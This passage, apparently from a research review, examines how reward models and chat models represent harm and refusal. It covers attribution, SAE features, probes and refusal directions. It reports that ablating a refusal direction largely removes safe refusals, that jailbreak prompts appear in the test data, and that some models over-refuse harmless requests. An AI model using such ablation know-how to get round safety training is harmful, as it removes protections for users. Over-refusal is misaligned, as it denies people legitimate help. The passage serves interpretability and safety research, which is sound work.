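The split shows how much each part added to the score, but not what the score would have been without that part. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of part $j$, and let $c_j^{-k}$ be its contribution after part $k$ is removed. Leaving the rescaling aside, removing part $k$ lowers the score by

$$r - r^{-k} = c_k + \sum_{j \text{ after } k}\left(c_j - c_j^{-k}\right).$$

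The sum is negative if later parts compensate for the missing one, and positive if they depended on it.

Suppose a small reward model has three parts. The first identifies what the user is asking, and the other two produce nothing without it. The second normally adds 3 to the score, and the third normally adds 1, or 4 if the second is missing.

| Part | Contribution | Fall in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
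| First | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

The contributions correctly add up to the score of 4, but they rank the parts in the opposite order from the effects of removing each part. The two columns agree only for the last part, because nothing comes after it.

### Contributions and patching in two reward models

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared contributions with the effects of activation patching in two open 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. The test used data from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Some pairs test helpfulness and others test safety, but each model gives both kinds the same type of score. Neither model has a separate danger output in this test, so the comparison is between two kinds of answer pair.

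| | Skywork, helpfulness | Skywork, safety | ArmoRM, helpfulness | ArmoRM, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two scores | 6.4 | 9.4 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Depth at which half the gap has formed (1 = last layer) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Parts most often among the top ten contributors | MLPs 31, 30, 29 | MLPs 31, 30, 29 | MLPs 31, 30, 29 | MLPs 31 and 12, attention 30 |
| Rank correlation of contributions with patching effects | −0.445 | −0.067 | −0.282 | +0.075 |

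The first three rows are based on 200 pairs of each kind. Layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 31 is the last. In Skywork, the same three MLPs led for both kinds, and each was among the top ten contributors for at least 186 of the 200 pairs. A list of leading layers would therefore look much the same for a safety verdict as for a helpfulness verdict. Nadaf also compared the top ten parts across four kinds of pair, including correctness and verbosity. Any two kinds shared at least nine of the ten parts in Skywork, but only six to eight in ArmoRM.

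The difference probably comes from ArmoRM's design. It scores an answer on 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf's software uses a plain average of the 19, so the contributions it calculates don't describe ArmoRM's actual score. A dangerous request may well shift weight towards the safety objectives, and the average wouldn't reflect that shift.

The last row of the table looks like evidence that attribution works differently for safety. For helpfulness, contributions correlated negatively with the patching effects in both models, so they were somewhat misleading. For safety, the contributions were nearly unrelated to those effects.

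A rough test of the difference uses Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_{\text{safety}}) - \operatorname{artanh}(\rho_{\text{helpfulness}})}{\sqrt{2/(64-3)}}.$$

This is (−0.067 + 0.478) / 0.181, or about 2.3, for Skywork and about 2.0 for ArmoRM. Researchers usually treat values of about 2 or more as unlikely to be due to chance.

However, each correlation comes from only one safety pair and one helpfulness pair of answers. Measuring 64 parts of the network doesn't show how much the correlation varies from pair to pair. The parts also influence each other, so they aren't the 64 independent measurements that the formula assumes. ArmoRM is a weak second test too, because Nadaf used the first pair of each kind for both models, so the answers were probably the same.

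A proper comparison would calculate the correlation for each of many pairs of both kinds, then compare the two sets of correlations. Patching every part of Skywork takes about 30 minutes per pair on one high-end graphics processor, so 50 pairs of each kind would take about 50 hours.

The patching method would need fixing first. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contributions came from MLPs 31, 30 and 29 (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), while the largest patching effects came from MLPs 0 and 1 and attention 0 (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09). Nadaf reports that patching the late MLPs had almost no effect and attributes this to parallel paths compensating for them. But only the rescaling step follows MLP 31, so no later layer can compensate for it.

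The answers' lengths may be a better explanation. Contributions are measured only at the final token, while patching replaces activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its own activations. Patching MLP 31 then can't change the score, because that MLP processes each token separately and the score depends only on the final token.

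This could produce the apparent difference between helpfulness and safety. Preferred answers are often long in helpfulness pairs but are often short refusals in safety pairs. An effect from late MLPs could then appear in safety pairs but not in helpfulness pairs. Patching only the final token, from the end of one answer to the end of the other, would remove this problem.

Nadaf also looked for directions in Skywork's activations that represent six concepts, including helpfulness but not harmfulness. Adding the helpfulness direction to the activations raised the score by 0.85 per unit. For each of the six concepts, the effect on the score was 2.8 to 2.9 times the direction's alignment with $w$, so the experiment adds little information beyond the alignment itself.

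### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova used their helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed reward models for a more direct comparison. They trained each kind three times from each of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, for a total of 54 reward models.

Removing the neurons tied to helpfulness lowered the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by an average of 7 percentage points. Removing those tied to harmlessness lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points. Both averages combine large falls with large rises, so the bigger drop does not necessarily mean that harmlessness depends more heavily on a few neurons. The mix of falls and rises is clear in XSTest, one of the tests, which contains dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that merely look alarming.

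| Model and type of request | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness model, should refuse | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Harmlessness model, should answer | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness model, should refuse | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Helpfulness model, should answer | 91.4% | 70.1% |

All four figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own goal and suppresses the other. A simpler explanation is that removing the neurons weakened the models' preferences in general, and the scores did move closer to zero. The chosen neurons mattered more than randomly chosen ones, but they may affect the score as a whole rather than anything specific to danger or usefulness.

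The gap between 7 and 12 points also shrinks when the models' starting accuracies are similar. On tests of their own goal where starting accuracy was at least 79%, the helpfulness models lost 18 to 24 points and the harmlessness models lost 22 to 27.

The harmlessness model is also a poor harm predictor because it preferred a refusal for 94.2% of the harmless requests, almost as often as for the dangerous ones (98.7%). It had mostly learned to prefer refusals, so its "harmlessness neurons" may have little to do with danger. The models trained on both goals told the requests apart much better, with accuracies of 86.1% and 63.9%.

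The neurons tied to helpfulness and those tied to harmlessness overlap by about half, compared with about 30% in random draws with the same number of neurons from each layer. Some of this overlap may not come from the goals themselves, because the two models started as copies of the same language model and some neurons are active on almost any text. Checking how many of the shared neurons were already among the most active in the original model would show how much of the overlap comes from the two goals.

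In the models trained on both goals, the shared neurons mattered most. Removing them lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while removing the neurons tied to only one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. GPT-2 large was an exception among the six original models, because removing the selected neurons had little effect on any of its reward models.

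Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed models, once from the helpfulness models and once from the harmlessness models. They scored each test +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if the directions were opposite. On harmlessness tests, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were only −0.04 and +0.09. The evidence that shared neurons affect accuracy in opposite ways, depending on which models their activations come from, is therefore almost entirely from the harmlessness tests.

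Danger and usefulness scores can have separate explanations even when they depend on the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, and a system calculates usefulness as $a + b$ and danger as $a - b$. Usefulness is 7, with contributions of 4 and 3. Danger is 1, with contributions of 4 and −3. Both explanations are exact, and they differ because $b$ raises usefulness and lowers danger, even though removing either neuron would change both scores.

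We can't recover the two explanations from a single score, just as we couldn't from the robot's combined score. If a reward model outputs usefulness minus twice the danger, its score is $3b - a$, but many other pairs of formulas for usefulness and danger would give the same result. The model may not even estimate danger separately.

### Looking for safety features

Sparse autoencoders might help here, because they look for features that stand for danger specifically. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the preferred answers ($h^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h^-$), and calculated

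$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got the top rating.

The top feature had a score of 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred answers as in rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which is strange for a feature that is more active in the safer answers. Perhaps the feature responds to the subject of harm, which refusals often mention in explaining what the model won't help with. If so, GPT-4o identified the topic correctly but was wrong to say that the content engages in or promotes harm.

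Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 random features with those of human raters. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. But GPT-4o and the human raters saw the same example texts, so their agreement shows that the labels are plausible, not that they are faithful. The score $s$ measures how a feature differs between answers rather than how much it affects the reward, and later layers could ignore the feature or compensate for it.

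SAFER covers only safety and leaves helpfulness to future work. Researchers could run the same procedure on helpfulness comparisons, but they would need to match the amount of data and check the labels equally carefully for both safety and helpfulness.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the later layers altogether. Their reward model stops halfway through the original network, converts the final token's activations into features $z_i$, and adds these up with learned weights:

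$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

This sum is the last step in computing the score, so deleting feature $i$ lowers the score by exactly its contribution, $w_i z_i$. The features associated with preferred answers included one for ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, and one for calculations and programming. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether the ethical features are described more or less accurately than the technical ones. The formula doesn't explain why a feature is active, which still depends on half of the original network.

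### Changing the answer

Even if a reward model has no separate danger estimate, we can ask how its score changes when an answer becomes more dangerous but stays equally useful. Suppose a model gives these scores to four answers:

| | Detailed | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 5 |
| Dangerous | 1 | 4 |

Danger lowers the detailed answer's score by 7 points but the vague answer's by only 1. Detail adds 3 points to a safe answer and takes 3 away from a dangerous one. This model has no single "effect of danger" because the effect depends on how detailed the answer is, but each difference is well defined and can be measured without access to any neurons.

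Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one of 15 attributes at a time, including helpfulness and harmlessness. Each rewrite made the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better on that attribute, and the researchers checked whether the reward model's preference flipped.

They ran this test separately on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so it is one of the few tools with results for both. They could flip the preference both by making the preferred answer worse and by making the rejected one better in 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 69% of the harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness result varied more between samples, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points compared with 5 for helpfulness, so the difference may not be meaningful.

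Jiang and colleagues found a clearer difference when they compared three reward models. For each model, they ranked the 15 attributes by how often worsening the preferred answer on that attribute flipped the model's preference, then measured how well the rankings agreed (1 would be perfect agreement).

| Models compared | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa v1 and DeBERTa v2 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
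| DeBERTa v2 and Pythia | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| DeBERTa v1 and Pythia | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The lower agreement between explanations of harmlessness probably comes from what the models were trained on, not from anything special about judging harm. Both low figures involve DeBERTa v2, the only one of the three models trained on the harmlessness data. The other two agreed with each other equally well on both kinds of data.

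DeBERTa v2's scores changed most when rewrites made an answer more harmful, less sensitive or less neutral, or answered a question the original had avoided. This is desirable, but some individual examples were surprising. In one, a user asked about betting on dog fights. The reward model correctly gave the preferred answer, which avoided the question, a higher score than the rejected one, but the preferred answer's score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful. Adding details about how to spot a winning dog also raised the rejected answer's score, in one case above that of the preferred answer.

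Rewriting an answer rarely changes only one thing. Making it more harmful may also make it more informative, and the score could then stay the same because the two effects cancel out. To isolate the effect of danger, researchers would need all four answers in the table above and independent ratings to confirm that each pair differs in only one respect.

### The best and worst possible words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models, including Skywork and ArmoRM, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

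In all ten models, most tokens got low scores and a few got much higher ones. In eight of the ten, scores also rose more steeply with a word's positivity among positive words than among negative ones.

When Christian and colleagues asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. The models therefore seem to be most sensitive to whatever makes a good answer to the question, rather than less sensitive to harm in general. The experiment compares high scores with low ones, not helpfulness with safety, and its one-word answers are very different from a real conversation.

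The lowest-scoring tokens also show why a low score shouldn't be read as a danger estimate. In one model they were mostly slurs and words for violence, while in another from the same developer they were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even though the question had nothing to do with harm. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear more often in rejected answers in the training data. If so, some of the models' apparent sensitivity to harm may be a response to any mention of certain groups.

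### Turning a reward model into written rules

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to describe a reward model's whole behaviour in words. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A second language model used each rubric to judge pairs of answers, and the training rewarded rubrics that led it to prefer the same answers as the reward model.

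They did this for two reward models. One had learned from the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The published part of the ordinary users' rubric has no safety category, and it includes a note that the reward model may penalise too much caution. The experts' rubric has a safety and ethics category, which covers refusing unsafe requests and protecting privacy. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so this contrast doesn't come only from their values.

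For the ordinary users, the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new comparisons. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model had smoothed out some of the noise in those choices. Sodhi and colleagues don't report agreement separately for safety and helpfulness.

One rubric from the middle of the experts' training run gave safety a weight of 5% and task fulfilment 30%. The reward model doesn't necessarily weight task fulfilment six times as heavily as safety, because the rubric also had a separate set of rules for sensitive topics. An earlier rubric instead capped the overall score of any answer with instructions that would facilitate harm. The later rubrics dropped most of the explicit weights and caps and matched the reward model better.

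Rare harm causes the same problem for rubrics as for other simple imitations of a harm predictor. If safety decides only 2% of the comparisons, ignoring it would lower a rubric's agreement by at most 2 percentage points. Training for agreement would therefore do little to make the rubric describe the safety rules accurately, even if the reward model applied them very strictly.

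## Finding internal features for rare harms

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss rare harms for much the same reason those rubrics do. An SAE is trained to minimise average error, so it can reproduce a language model's activations well without having a feature for a rare harm. A researcher who searches the SAE's features may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent that harm.

### Why training favours common concepts

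In symbols, an SAE turns a model's activations $x$ into feature strengths $f_i$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training sets the weights $e_i$, the constants $b_i$ and $b$, and each feature's direction $d_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising the average over all tokens of

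$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE reproduces the activations. The second penalises feature activations, so only a few features are active at a time. Many newer SAEs penalise the number of active features instead, or fix that number in advance.

Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss depends on how dangerous a concept is. Leaving out a concept adds the square of its size in the activations to the error on every token where it appears. Including a concept with a squared size of 4 therefore reduces the average error per token by 0.04 if the concept appears in 1 of 100 tokens, but by only 0.00004 if it appears in 1 of 100,000. If the SAE has room for only one of these concepts, its loss is lower with the more common one. The sparsity penalty shrinks both reductions by the same proportion, so it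 doesn't change which is larger. For the two reductions to be equal, the rare concept would need a squared size 1,000 times as large, which means activations about 32 times as strong.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a general model. If concept $i$ appears in a share $p_i$ of tokens and the SAE spends $n_i$ features on it, the total loss is

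$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on tokens that contain the concept. When every concept needs just one feature, the best SAE with $N$ features learns the $N$ most common concepts.

Some common concepts could each take up many features. If a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, an SAE can keep reducing its error by covering the circle with ever narrower features. In a simulation with one such concept, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. But Michaud and colleagues also found shapes for which extra features soon stopped helping, and they don't know which kind is typical of real models.

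Even very large SAEs have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, note that the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. This SAE had 34 million features, of which about 65% were "dead", meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Lack of space therefore can't be the whole explanation. A rare concept also gives the SAE few examples from which to form a feature. (Some of the dead features might stand for concepts too rare to appear in the sample.)

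SAEs also have trouble with rare concepts unrelated to harm. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs for an image model found common parts of fish more precisely than rare ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), very few birds in the dataset had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the best-matching feature showed them. Rare signs that an answer is useful should therefore be as easy to miss as rare harms.

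### A refusal direction missing from web text

The relevant frequency is the one in the SAE's own training data. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, illustrates this. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, used activations from the middle of the network and were trained on 400 million tokens.

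The researchers then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each SAE's features. They had calculated this direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. One feature from the chat SAE matched this direction more closely than 32 features from the Pile SAE.

The usual quality score only weakly indicated how much the two SAEs would differ on refusal. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variation in activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%.

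The Pile SAE had a feature related to harm, but it responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The chat SAE's best feature was active at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal. Web text often mentions violence but rarely contains requests for help with it. The training data also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained with conversations on the base model (the version before chat training) reconstructed the direction better than one trained with the Pile on the chat model.

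O'Neill and colleagues cite this result as a reason to train SAEs on narrower data. But it comes from one small model and one SAE per dataset, and it may not be specific to harm. The Pile contains few chatbot conversations of any kind, so an SAE trained on it may also lack features for harmless requests and helpful answers. Rebuilding a direction for, say, "the user wants working code" with the same two SAEs would have tested this.

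In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen3 chat models on educational web pages and still found features that push the models towards refusing. They chose the features by how active they were on the words of a sample refusal, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The features may therefore represent apologetic wording, which is common on the web, rather than harm.

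### SAEs for a single subject

If a subject is too rare in the training data, engineers can change the data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a general SAE and a small sample of text on the chosen subject. They search the language model's training data for similar passages and continue training the SAE on those. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of sample text to find 13.9 million tokens of training text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword.

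The resulting SAE covered a larger share of rare physics words, and a version for toxic text had a similar advantage. A word counted as covered if it was among the ten words that some feature promoted most strongly. This measures vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether the SAE can recognise a toxic request that uses ordinary words.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Instead of averaging the losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ in a batch, they minimised

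$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right),$$

where a larger "tilt" $t$ puts more weight on the worst losses. Consider a batch of 100 tokens in which the loss is 5 on one token, which involves a rare harm, and 1 on all the others. Under ordinary averaging, the harm token has 1% of the influence on the next training step. With a tilt of 1 it has 36%, and with a tilt of 10 it has nearly all of it.

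The tilt gives more weight to whatever the SAE reproduces badly, which could be a rare harm or a line of garbled text. Because it corrects for rarity, it would help a rare usefulness concept as much as a rare harm. In the physics tests, a language model could predict the features' activity better from their descriptions when the SAE was trained with both specialised data and the tilt, but not with specialised data alone.

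The main practical test used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing gender-related features found with a general SAE gave an accuracy of 76.0% for the worst-off group, such as male nurses, compared with 88.5% using the specialised SAE. After the classifier's final retraining, the two results were almost equal (89.0% and 89.5%). Gender is also not a rare concept in biographies. Sam Marks, who helped to develop the original version of this test, has since pointed out that deleting gendered words also works well.

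Later work found larger gains in how well SAEs reproduce activations. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. On that kind of text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variation in activations than general SAEs. They had features for specific ideas such as infectious mononucleosis, while many of the general SAEs' features responded to words like "often" and "used".

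Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the original SAE and train a small second one on its errors. Adding the two outputs together gave these results for a Qwen model:

| Type of text | Variation explained, original SAE | With a second SAE for that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

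On general text, the score stayed between 0.717 and 0.719 regardless of which second SAE was added. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates raised its score on the debates to 0.850 but cut its score on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

This helps when comparing harm with usefulness, because researchers could add 1,024 features for a harm, as many as Koriagin and colleagues added for each subject, without changing the features they already use to explain helpfulness. Finding the data would be harder, since each second SAE learned from a billion tokens and few rare harms could supply that much text. None of the three subjects was a harm, and nobody knows how well the method works with much less text.

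### Simple probes for harmful intent

Finding a known harm takes fewer resources with a linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the model's activations into a probability. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples of the harm, so it needs enough good labels, but the harm doesn't have to be common in a huge collection of text.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and SAEs detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 requests for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Some of these 3,850 requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

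The linear probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation requests and 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature separated even the training requests well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it performed clearly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

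Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its score was 0.0018 lower than that of the probe on the original activations for requests like those in training, and 0.048 lower for new requests. With the chat-trained SAE, the gap on new requests was 0.039. The SAE therefore discarded information about harmful intent, which lowered the score mainly on new requests.

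Rarity doesn't fully explain this. When Smith and colleagues added the probe's own training requests to the SAE's chat data, even many times over, they saw no significant improvement, though they acknowledge that their measurements may be too noisy to show one. Another possible explanation is that the model represents "harmful intent" as a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can add together but which are too many for a short list of features to capture. The same problem could arise for a broad usefulness concept, such as "this answer solves the user's problem".

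SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers then removed such formatting differences, which probably helped the linear probe do so well on new requests.

Marks objected that the test is weak evidence about SAEs themselves. Even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier handle new requests, since using fewer concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Another reader suggested that the SAE may have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one behind the labels. Explaining the model's judgment requires the model's own concept, which a probe trained on human labels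 could miss.

The interpretability company Goodfire raised a different objection in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, a post about detecting personal data. It argues that most comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they use clean labels and test cases much like the training cases. This objection applies less to the DeepMind experiment, where the test cases were deliberately different from the training cases.

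In other comparisons, SAEs have a small advantage at best. On Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers described an SAE trained with extra synthetic text about biology. Classifiers based on its features did best on synthetic test data, but classifiers based on raw activations did slightly better on data written by people. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers a much wider range of classification tasks and reports no consistent gain from adding SAEs to simpler methods. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports the same result under difficult conditions and warns that low reconstruction error may not predict usefulness for such tasks.

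A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the harm, but not that the model uses it. The probe's weights also don't break the harm down into parts that a person could name. Probes are therefore a good benchmark for an SAE but can't fully replace it as an explanation.

### Missing features and shifting ones

It would be a mistake to treat everything an SAE fails to reproduce as a store of undiscovered harms. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error into two parts:

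$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r.$$

The matrix $B$ gives the best linear prediction of the error from the original activations $x$, and $r$ is the remainder. If the SAE lacks a feature for a concept, the concept's direction is still in $x$, so a linear prediction can recover at least some of it. Missing concepts should therefore show up mainly in $Bx$.

About half of the error was linearly predictable. The rest, $r$, seemed to contain fewer concepts that a bigger SAE could learn. It stayed roughly the same size as the SAEs grew (at least in the middle layers), and new SAEs trained on it had higher errors and features that were harder to interpret. A large error on dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence that the SAE lacks a feature for the danger. The results for the medical SAEs are consistent with this, because specialising them mostly removed the linearly predictable part of the error.

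Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same passages as small ones. If an SAE does badly on requests about poison, a larger one probably will too.

A feature may also exist already but respond to something new after safety training. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models using general text, then applied them to the chat versions. The share of variation the SAEs left unexplained rose by only 7–8% on average. About 5% came from switching to chat text and 2–3% from switching to the chat model, so the data again mattered more than the model.

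Galichin and colleagues then examined refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For the model before and after chat training, they selected the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists, although the SAE was the same. Chat training seems to have made existing features respond to harmful instructions, a change they call feature drift.

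The direction rebuilt from the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the one rebuilt from the base model's features. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%. The features therefore matter for refusal, even though they capture only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length (0.51²).

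This contradicts the Qwen1.5 experiment less than it seems to. In both experiments, an SAE trained on general text reproduced most chat activations well but the refusal direction poorly. The newer experiment also found that dozens of the general SAE's features, used together, were enough to control refusals. Anyone who searched for a single "harm feature" would probably have missed them.

Drift also makes old labels unreliable. A feature labelled from web text may have a different role in the chat model, so researchers should relabel features using the model and the kind of text they want to explain. Features for usefulness may drift just as much, but Galichin and colleagues tested only refusal.

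### A matched test for harm and usefulness

These results suggest a way to test whether harm itself is hard for an SAE to represent. For example, the test could use a request for help with poisoning somebody as the harm and an answer that checks its own arithmetic as the usefulness concept.

The first task is to count how often the harm occurs in the SAE's training data, searching by meaning as well as by keyword and checking a sample by hand. If 1 in 100,000 tokens involves the harm, a training set of 400 million tokens contains 4,000 such tokens, which come from only 200 requests if each contains 20 of them. Muhamed and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues that an SAE may need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about 100,000 features to capture this harm, so one with 32,768 would probably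 miss it.

The next step is to train three classifiers on the same labelled examples. One uses the original activations, one uses the activations as rebuilt by the SAE, and one uses only a few SAE features.

| Original activations | Rebuilt activations | A few features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The layer doesn't represent the harm in a simple way, or there are too few labels |
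| Good | Poor | Poor | The SAE has lost the information |
| Good | Good | Poor | The information is spread over many features |
| Good | Good | Good | The features are worth examining |

All three need testing on kinds of harm absent from their training examples. A classifier trained on requests about household chemicals should also flag a harmful request about poisonous mushrooms, but not a worried parent's question about either. This testing matters because the SAE's losses in the DeepMind results barely showed on familiar requests.

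Even a few good features still need to be compared with a random baseline and described in their own right. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best feature for a concept can itself be a better match for a different concept. For example, the best feature for poisoning requests might represent chemistry.

Researchers can then repeat every step for the usefulness concept. The two concepts should be equally frequent in the SAE's training data and have the same number of labelled examples. They should also be about the same size in the activations, because capturing a concept twice as large reduces the SAE's error by four times as much, and the larger concept is easier to learn. Adding a common harm and an equally common usefulness concept would show how much of any difference comes from rarity.

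Suppose switching from the original activations to a few features lowers AUC by 0.10 for the rare harm, 0.09 for the rare usefulness concept and 0.02 for each of the common ones. Rarity would then explain nearly all of the problem. If AUC for the rare usefulness concept instead fell by only 0.02, the researchers would need another explanation, such as the wide variety of requests that people call harmful.

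## What a language model's refusal responds to

Even a good SAE feature for poisoning requests doesn't explain why a chatbot refused a particular request. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process, meaning to stop a frozen program, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with violence. Asking why it refused combines three questions: whether the model's activations represented the request as harmful, whether the decision to refuse depended on that representation, and which words triggered the refusal.

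The word "kill" might trigger a refusal even if the activations contain no sign of harm, so finding out what the activations contain and what caused the refusal requires different tools. A probe can show whether the activations contain information about harm, activation patching can show whether the decision depends on that information, and attribution to the input can show which words mattered.

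### Harm without refusal, refusal without harm

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations governed whether it refused. Zhao and colleagues point out that other researchers often assumed this refusal direction also represented harmfulness and used it to predict harm. Zhao and colleagues identified a separate harmfulness direction. Adding it to the activations made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment about harm. In their experiments, a model could also refuse an instruction that it internally judged harmless.

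If recognising harm is separate from refusing, it should help to cause the refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they listed the SAE features that most affected refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were on every list. The researchers treated these as refusal features and the others, which were specific to some categories, as harm features. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features weakened them by only 5% and 19%.

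This is good evidence that some features affect others in the process that produces a refusal. The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less well supported, because they depend on how many lists a feature appeared on, not on what it represents. A feature that represents danger in general would appear on all seven lists and so be labeled a refusal feature.

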